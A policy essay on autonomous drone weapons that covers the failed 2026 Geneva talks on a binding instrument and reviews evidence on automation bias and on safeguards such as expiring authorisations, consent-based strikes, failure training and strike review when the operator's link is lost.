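The review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that draws on Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the conference. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new measure. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, although its forces are developing drones that choose targets.

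The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol among the options. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a resolution that 163 of them had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

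That figure is well above the 100 or so countries that pressed for binding rules in Geneva. The two numbers measure different things, since a state can vote in New York for negotiating an instrument and still prefer a non-binding one, and not every UN member belongs to the convention. Neither number shows how the states with the most advanced drones will behave.

### How much human involvement is enough

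Horowitz holds that the human judgment that matters is the decision to authorise force before launch. This position is the easiest to apply to link loss, because the commander's duties are the same whether or not the link holds. He must know the weapon, the area and the likely targets, and he answers for the result. Horowitz also argues on military grounds that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that a rule requiring a live link would stop them from using their weapons when they needed them most.

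The comparison with ordinary munitions is sound for a target lock, where the operator has chosen the object much as a gunner chooses an aiming point. It is weaker for a drone that searches for targets, because the person who launches it "may not know precisely which target will be struck", according to Anews. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define what is appropriate. A commander who has studied the software's errors in the strike area and one who has read only the manufacturer's description could therefore both claim to meet the standard.

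Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that must react at once would be exempt. The group argues that with less time, a human supervisor would approve the system's decisions without really evaluating them. More broadly, it worries that people are least able to catch an autonomous system's mistakes in the conditions that make autonomy valuable, such as when engagements are fast or communications are lost.

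An inspector can check a fixed number, unlike a standard such as "appropriate". But five seconds is little time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and in the four-drone simulation up to 30 seconds' warning did not prevent strikes on friendly targets. A five-second requirement would rule out the worst arrangements but would not make the remaining ones reliable.

The proposal is also hardest to apply when the link is lost. An operator who chooses a truck and locks on before the link fails could have had his five seconds to decide. If the link fails first, nobody can decide during the window, so the drone must abort or fly under a waiver. The group wants full autonomy to be an exception tailored to the mission. On a front where one drone in three lost its link before lock-on, commanders would have a reason to sign the waiver before every flight, and the exception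 would become normal practice. The limit's effect would then depend on who may grant waivers and whether anyone counts them. Congress has shown some interest in legislating, since a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Most supporters of a ban want to prohibit only some of the weapons that work without an operator. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The UN human rights office has also warned that, without a prohibition, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people,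 a concern that applies however careful any particular army is.

Either proposal would probably still allow a drone to finish an attack on a truck it has already locked onto, but would ban one that searches a wood for soldiers. Drones that search for vehicles are harder to classify because vehicles have people inside. The ICRC's proposal might ban them as weapons that target people or only restrict them, depending on wording that states have yet to agree on. Either proposal would also be difficult to enforce, because a software update can turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one.

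A ban on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people could also miss attacks that kill civilians. If Ukrainian specialists are right about the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the Russian drone looked for propane tanks and behaved much as its operators expected, so the ban might not have covered it. The people who sent it there were already subject to the 1977 rules.

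## Design and training measures, and the evidence for them

The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, but it does not specify which ones keep people from relying too much on a machine. Some measures apply before launch, some while the link is weak and some after the strike. Researchers have mostly tested measures that influence a person who can still see a screen, and have done little testing of those that would keep working without a link.

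| Measure | Tests with people | Effect once the link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation that expires | Proposed only | Still works if the drone can judge the time, place or object |
| Abort when the drone loses the locked object | Proposed only | Still works if the software notices the loss |
| Training that includes failures | Students in simulators | Only through choices people made earlier |
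| Accountability | Pilots in a simulator, with mixed results | Only through choices people made earlier |
| Help that switches on when the operator falls behind | 16 young adults in a simulator | None |
| Consent instead of a veto | 41 people in a simulator | Still works, because silence means no strike |
| Showing the software's confidence | Pilots and a medical study | None for the operator, though the software can abort on a low score |
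| Cable or relay | Cable used in combat, not tested against over-reliance | Makes the loss less likely |
| Recording and reviewing strikes | Proposed only | Informs the next mission |

### Limits on what the drone may do alone

Suppose a commander authorises a strike on one particular truck, and the drone loses sight of it. If the truck can drive at 10 metres per second, after 30 seconds it could be anywhere within 300 metres, an area of about 0.28 square kilometres. After two minutes it could be anywhere within 1.2 kilometres, an area of about 4.5 square kilometres. With an average of two similar trucks per square kilometre, the area would contain about 0.6 other trucks after 30 seconds and about nine after two minutes. The commander authorised a strike on only one truck, but after two minutes the software would be choosing among about ten. The number grows more slowly if the trucks have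 to stay on a road.

A permission to strike that expires after 30 seconds would stop the drone unless someone renewed it. This counters complacency because the permission lapses even if nobody notices a problem. It would also prevent every correct strike the drone would have made after the permission expired.

A time limit depends only on a clock. An area limit fails if spoofing has given the drone a false position, and a limit to one object, such as a truck, fails if the software has switched to another truck without registering the change. A commander who expects satellite navigation to fail should therefore rely more on time limits than on area limits.

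Aborting only when the drone loses the locked object is a narrower precaution than aborting every attack after link loss. Suppose the software loses track of the truck in 10 of 100 attacks and would find the right truck again in seven of them. Aborting those ten attacks gives up seven correct strikes and prevents three wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The other 90 attacks go ahead. If one strike in ten would go wrong, aborting every attack after link loss is worthwhile only if a wrong strike does more than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good.

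Large drones have long had cautious defaults. After losing contact, they may fly to a safe area or land by themselves, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*, which reports the views of Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studied drone crews at work. A munition built for one flight usually can't land, so its crew loses it whenever it aborts.

Researchers on automation bias do not appear to have tested any of these limits with commanders. A commander who trusts the software too much can also set the limits too wide.

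### Training that includes failures

Warning people that a machine can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could make mistakes, but only half saw it make any during training, when it failed to report two of ten faults.

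In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The warned group had apparently learned from its first miss, but in a real strike such a miss could kill civilians.

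The training did not reduce a different error, accepting a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students followed it, in nearly equal numbers from both groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Drone crews would therefore need to practise with wrong labels, with bystanders the software has not marked, and with locks that slip to another vehicle.

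In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe a larger experiment on the same kind of system, with 88 students. At the end of the session, 2 of the 44 students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start followed another one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in between were no more likely to err than those who had seen five. This is mild evidence against complacency growing with every success, but only 11 students made the error, too few to settle the question.

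Five of those 11 had opened every display they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. Four of the five seemed to have looked at the displays without taking in what they showed. Training crews to check their displays would not help an operator who zooms in on a harvester and still takes it for a rocket launcher.

Teaching people about typical mistakes helps somewhat. In the experiment with single students and pairs, Skitka told one group only that they could check the aid, told a second that they had to, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the third group did significantly better, and it still followed more than two in five. The lesson had no effect on omission errors.

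The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is consistent with these experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, since some trained people still made errors. Commanders therefore cannot rely on training to replace other safeguards.

Failure training can also teach too much distrust. Bahner and colleagues' aid missed a fifth of the faults in training. A crew that trained with that failure rate and then received software that misses one person in fifty might make needless checks or ignore correct warnings. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust fell sharply after an early failure and recovered slowly as the aid kept working. Trainers would need realistic error rates for the places where the crew will fly. They should also train commanders, whose decisions govern the flight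 after link loss, but these experiments tested only the people at the controls.

### Making people answer for the result

Accountability might give people a reason to check the automation, though it made no significant difference when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on airline pilots. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins found other studies that linked accountability to less bias and better performance, but noted that much of this research concerned people dealing with other people. Cummings (2006) warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that designers do not always recognise the ethical problems these systems create.

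After link loss, holding crews accountable for visible results can push them the wrong way, towards letting drones continue. If observers see only one wrong strike in ten, a crew that lets its drones continue will seldom have to answer for a mistake. If the crew aborts, its superiors will notice every lost drone and every target that escaped. A unit could instead hold the commander responsible for the authorisation by requiring him to record, whether or not anyone sees the strike, what he knew about the area, which error rate he assumed and why he allowed the drone to continue.

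### Help that depends on how the operator is doing

An operator's workload may be too high when flying under jamming and too low on a long patrol. Adaptive automation adjusts how much the software does to suit the situation or the person. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports two experiments that tested it.

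The first experiment had no automation and measured how often people noticed changes on a map while doing other tasks. Sixteen people aged 18 to 26 ran five-minute reconnaissance missions with one drone and one ground robot. They identified targets in the drone's picture, which disappeared after six seconds, gave the robot instructions when it stopped, and answered radio messages addressed to them. Eight times in each mission, a symbol on the map moved without warning, and they had to press a key if they noticed. They noticed 35 percent of the moves that occurred while they were working with the drone and 13 percent of those that occurred while the robot's status bar was flashing. Doubling the number of targets from 10 to 20 reduced the share they noticed while working with the drone from 42 to 28 percent.

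In the main experiment, another 16 people flew 12 missions each. In some they had no help. In others, recognition software took over identifying the targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far. The results for the second half of the missions were:

| | No help | Software always switched on | Software switched on if needed |
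|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload participants reported (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help improved awareness and reduced workload. The adaptive kind did significantly better on map changes and workload, but not on the questions. (The paper puts the gain in noticing map changes at 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another. A rise from 42.9 to 57.8 percent is a gain of about 35 percent.)

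The advantage of adaptive help is hard to explain, because the two kinds of help were almost the same. Parasuraman and colleagues report that the software switched on in all but four of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the missions with non-adaptive help. Even if the participants in those four missions had noticed every later change, the average would have risen by less than four percentage points, but the difference was 15. Chance or some unreported difference in procedure may explain the rest. The evidence that recognition software can free a busy person's attention is much stronger than the evidence that adapting it to the person adds anything.

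The experiment does not show that adaptive help reduces over-reliance either, because the results do not involve software errors and nobody had to catch one. Giving recognition software to whoever is falling behind means giving it to the person least able to check it. If the software is good, the freed attention may be worth that risk. Under heavy jamming, with a poor picture and an overloaded operator, the design could produce the trust in labels that it is meant to prevent. The method also needs to observe the operator, so it cannot adapt once the link is lost.

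### Asking for consent instead of leaving a veto

The software can request approval before it acts, or act unless someone objects. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared these arrangements in an experiment where 41 people each supervised four simulated drones that looked for soldiers and photographed what they found. Depending on the mission, the software gave no label, suggested one, filled one in for the operator to confirm, or filled in and confirmed one by itself, which the operator could change later. The software found about 92 percent of the targets and labelled about 92 percent of those correctly.

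Participants classified 89.1 percent of targets correctly when they had to confirm and 88.5 percent when they could only veto, compared with 84.3 percent without labels and 85.0 percent with suggestions. Their workload scores were also almost equal in the two more automated arrangements, at 54.0 and 52.6 out of 100, against about 61 in the other two. But when participants could only veto, they corrected the smallest share of wrong labels and found fewer of the soldiers the drones had missed. The researchers did not report a statistical test of that difference.

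The overall scores hide differences in how carefully operators supervised, because the software found and labelled most targets correctly. If the score counts all 26 targets in a mission, including the two the drones missed, an operator who accepted every label and searched for nothing would have scored about 85 percent. Requiring confirmation therefore barely raised workload or lowered accuracy, and it probably caught more errors.

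The result supports Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan's finding about vetoes in their smaller simulation. But nobody fired a weapon in the later study, and more than half of the participants had never flown a drone. Rebensky and colleagues also excluded six people as outliers for extreme trust or distrust scores. A veto would be most likely to fail with people who trust the machine completely, so the exclusion may have made the veto look safer than it is.

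If the link breaks, a system that needs the operator's consent will also not strike, while one that the operator can only veto will go ahead because no objection can reach it. The Blaze interceptor, which destroys itself when it loses its connection, follows the consent rule. A unit that adopts this rule for ground attacks will be unable to strike any target whose final confirmation is jammed, and it may be tempted to let the operator confirm earlier and earlier until the confirmation is a prior authorisation.

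Reminding operators to confirm is much weaker than requiring their consent. Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half of the students, and it made no difference to their errors. An "Are you sure?" pop-up before every target lock would probably do no better. Asking operators to confirm makes more sense after an interruption, when the link has returned and the scene may have changed.

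### Showing the operator how sure the software is

Someone who knows only that a system is right 92 percent of the time cannot tell which cases belong to the other 8 percent. McGuirl and Sarter made this point about pilots in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* and tested a continually updated display of the system's confidence. According to Taylor's slides for a defence conference, people's trust matched the system's reliability more closely with this display than with a single overall figure.

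The wording of the software's advice also matters. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had a display that reported the state of the aircraft, some had one that told them what to do, and the rest had no aid. Pilots did better with correct information from either display than with no aid, but worse with wrong information, especially when the display gave commands. For a drone, "possible armoured vehicle" would be safer wording than "engage".

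The software can also use a confidence score to decide when to ask the operator for a check. Suppose it makes 100 locks, eight of them wrong, and reports low confidence in 20, including six of the wrong ones. Checking all 100 takes the operator five minutes at three seconds each, and only 8 percent of the requests concern a real error. Checking only the 20 takes one minute, and 30 percent of the requests concern a real error, so the operator has more reason to take each one seriously. However, the two wrong locks that the software reported with high confidence now go through unchecked.

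The confidence score is useful only if it is accurate for the place where the crew is using the software. In the earlier example, the same software's flags were right 95 percent of the time over a vehicle park and 49 percent of the time over a busy road. If engineers have tuned the score to the park, a crew over the road will see high confidence beside labels that are wrong about half the time. People respond to claims of reliability, as the West Point cadets did when Kahn and colleagues described an adviser as extensively tested.

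Making operators more cautious can also slow them down and worsen their decisions. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, participants who saw that the AI had low confidence agreed with it less, took longer to decide and performed slightly worse. The paper attributes the worse performance to over-reliance, but these participants were relying on the AI less, so some may instead have rejected correct advice. An operator with a failing link and a few seconds left could make the same mistake, or lose the drone while deciding. Taylor's slides therefore recommend prompting people only when their trust needs correcting, for example after an operator has accepted thirty labels without zooming in.

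Once the link is lost, operators can no longer see the software's confidence score, but the software can still abort a strike when the score falls below a limit the commander chose. The underlying idea has been tested, but not in this use. It can prevent only those errors for which the score is below the limit.

### Explanations that persuade

Software can also explain a label, for instance by highlighting the part of the image that led to it. A good explanation could show the operator that the software mistook a shadow for a gun barrel. But an explanation could also make a mistake more convincing. If the software labels a combine harvester as a launcher and highlights its long unloading pipe, the operator might see a launcher too.

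*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected studies of explainable AI and found evidence of automation bias in nine and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks from their own work showed much weaker bias or none. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so its counts are approximate.) The survey suggests that much of the effect comes from participants who had no reason to review the advice.

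A study can show that explanations caused bias only by comparing people who received them with people who received the same advice without reasons. Still, the nine studies are enough to reject the assumption that explanations make people careful. Drone crews have expertise and a stake in the outcome, which should help, but they lack the time to study a highlighted picture. An explanation seems more useful to a commander or trainer examining the software's past errors than to an operator in the last seconds of an attack.

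### Keeping the link

An optical cable lets the operator intervene at any time, as long as the cable does not break or run out. A relay, such as a second aircraft that passes on the signal, can extend a radio link past hills or keep it out of reach of some jammers, but the enemy can attack or jam that aircraft too.

Neither cures over-reliance. The students who followed wrong instructions and the officer trainees who let four simulated drones strike friendly targets all had perfect connections. The link gives operators a chance to intervene, but they still need enough time, a clear view of the situation and the habit of checking. Axios reports that Cummings' other lessons from military drones concern confusing controls, signal delay, and supervisors who are overwhelmed when several drones need attention and bored when none do. In one case, operators shut down an engine when they meant to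 launch a missile.

### Reviewing the strikes nobody saw

A one-way drone destroys its own recording when it explodes, but its operator's equipment can still keep the last pictures, the target label, the confidence score, the time and the authorisation. These records matter because people's memories are unreliable, as with the pilots who recalled cues that had not been there. The records stop when the link is lost, and only a second drone or someone on the ground can show what happened after that.

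A unit could choose which strikes to observe at random, instead of watching mainly the places where it expects hits. Suppose 10 of 100 strikes after link loss go wrong, and the unit picks 30 before launch and sends a second drone to follow each one to impact. It should see about three wrong strikes, and the chance of seeing none is about 2 percent. With the selective observation described earlier, it saw one wrong strike in 28. Random observation requires 30 extra flights, and jamming may cut off the following drones too, although a reusable drone can carry its recording home.

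Crews could then train on the reviewed mistakes. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, experiencing one failure made people more careful for the rest of the session. Showing crews their own software's wrong strikes might have a similar effect, though nobody has shown how long it would last. The recordings would also add to the limited field evidence. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) notes that little research has observed operators working with autonomous drones outside simulators. Its small study of delivery pilots in New York State found few differences in their performance as autonomy increased.

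Reviewers are as prone to automation bias as operators. A reviewer who first reads "tank, 91 percent" is more likely to see a blurred shape as a tank. A unit can reduce this risk with little effort by having reviewers write down what they see before they learn the software's label.
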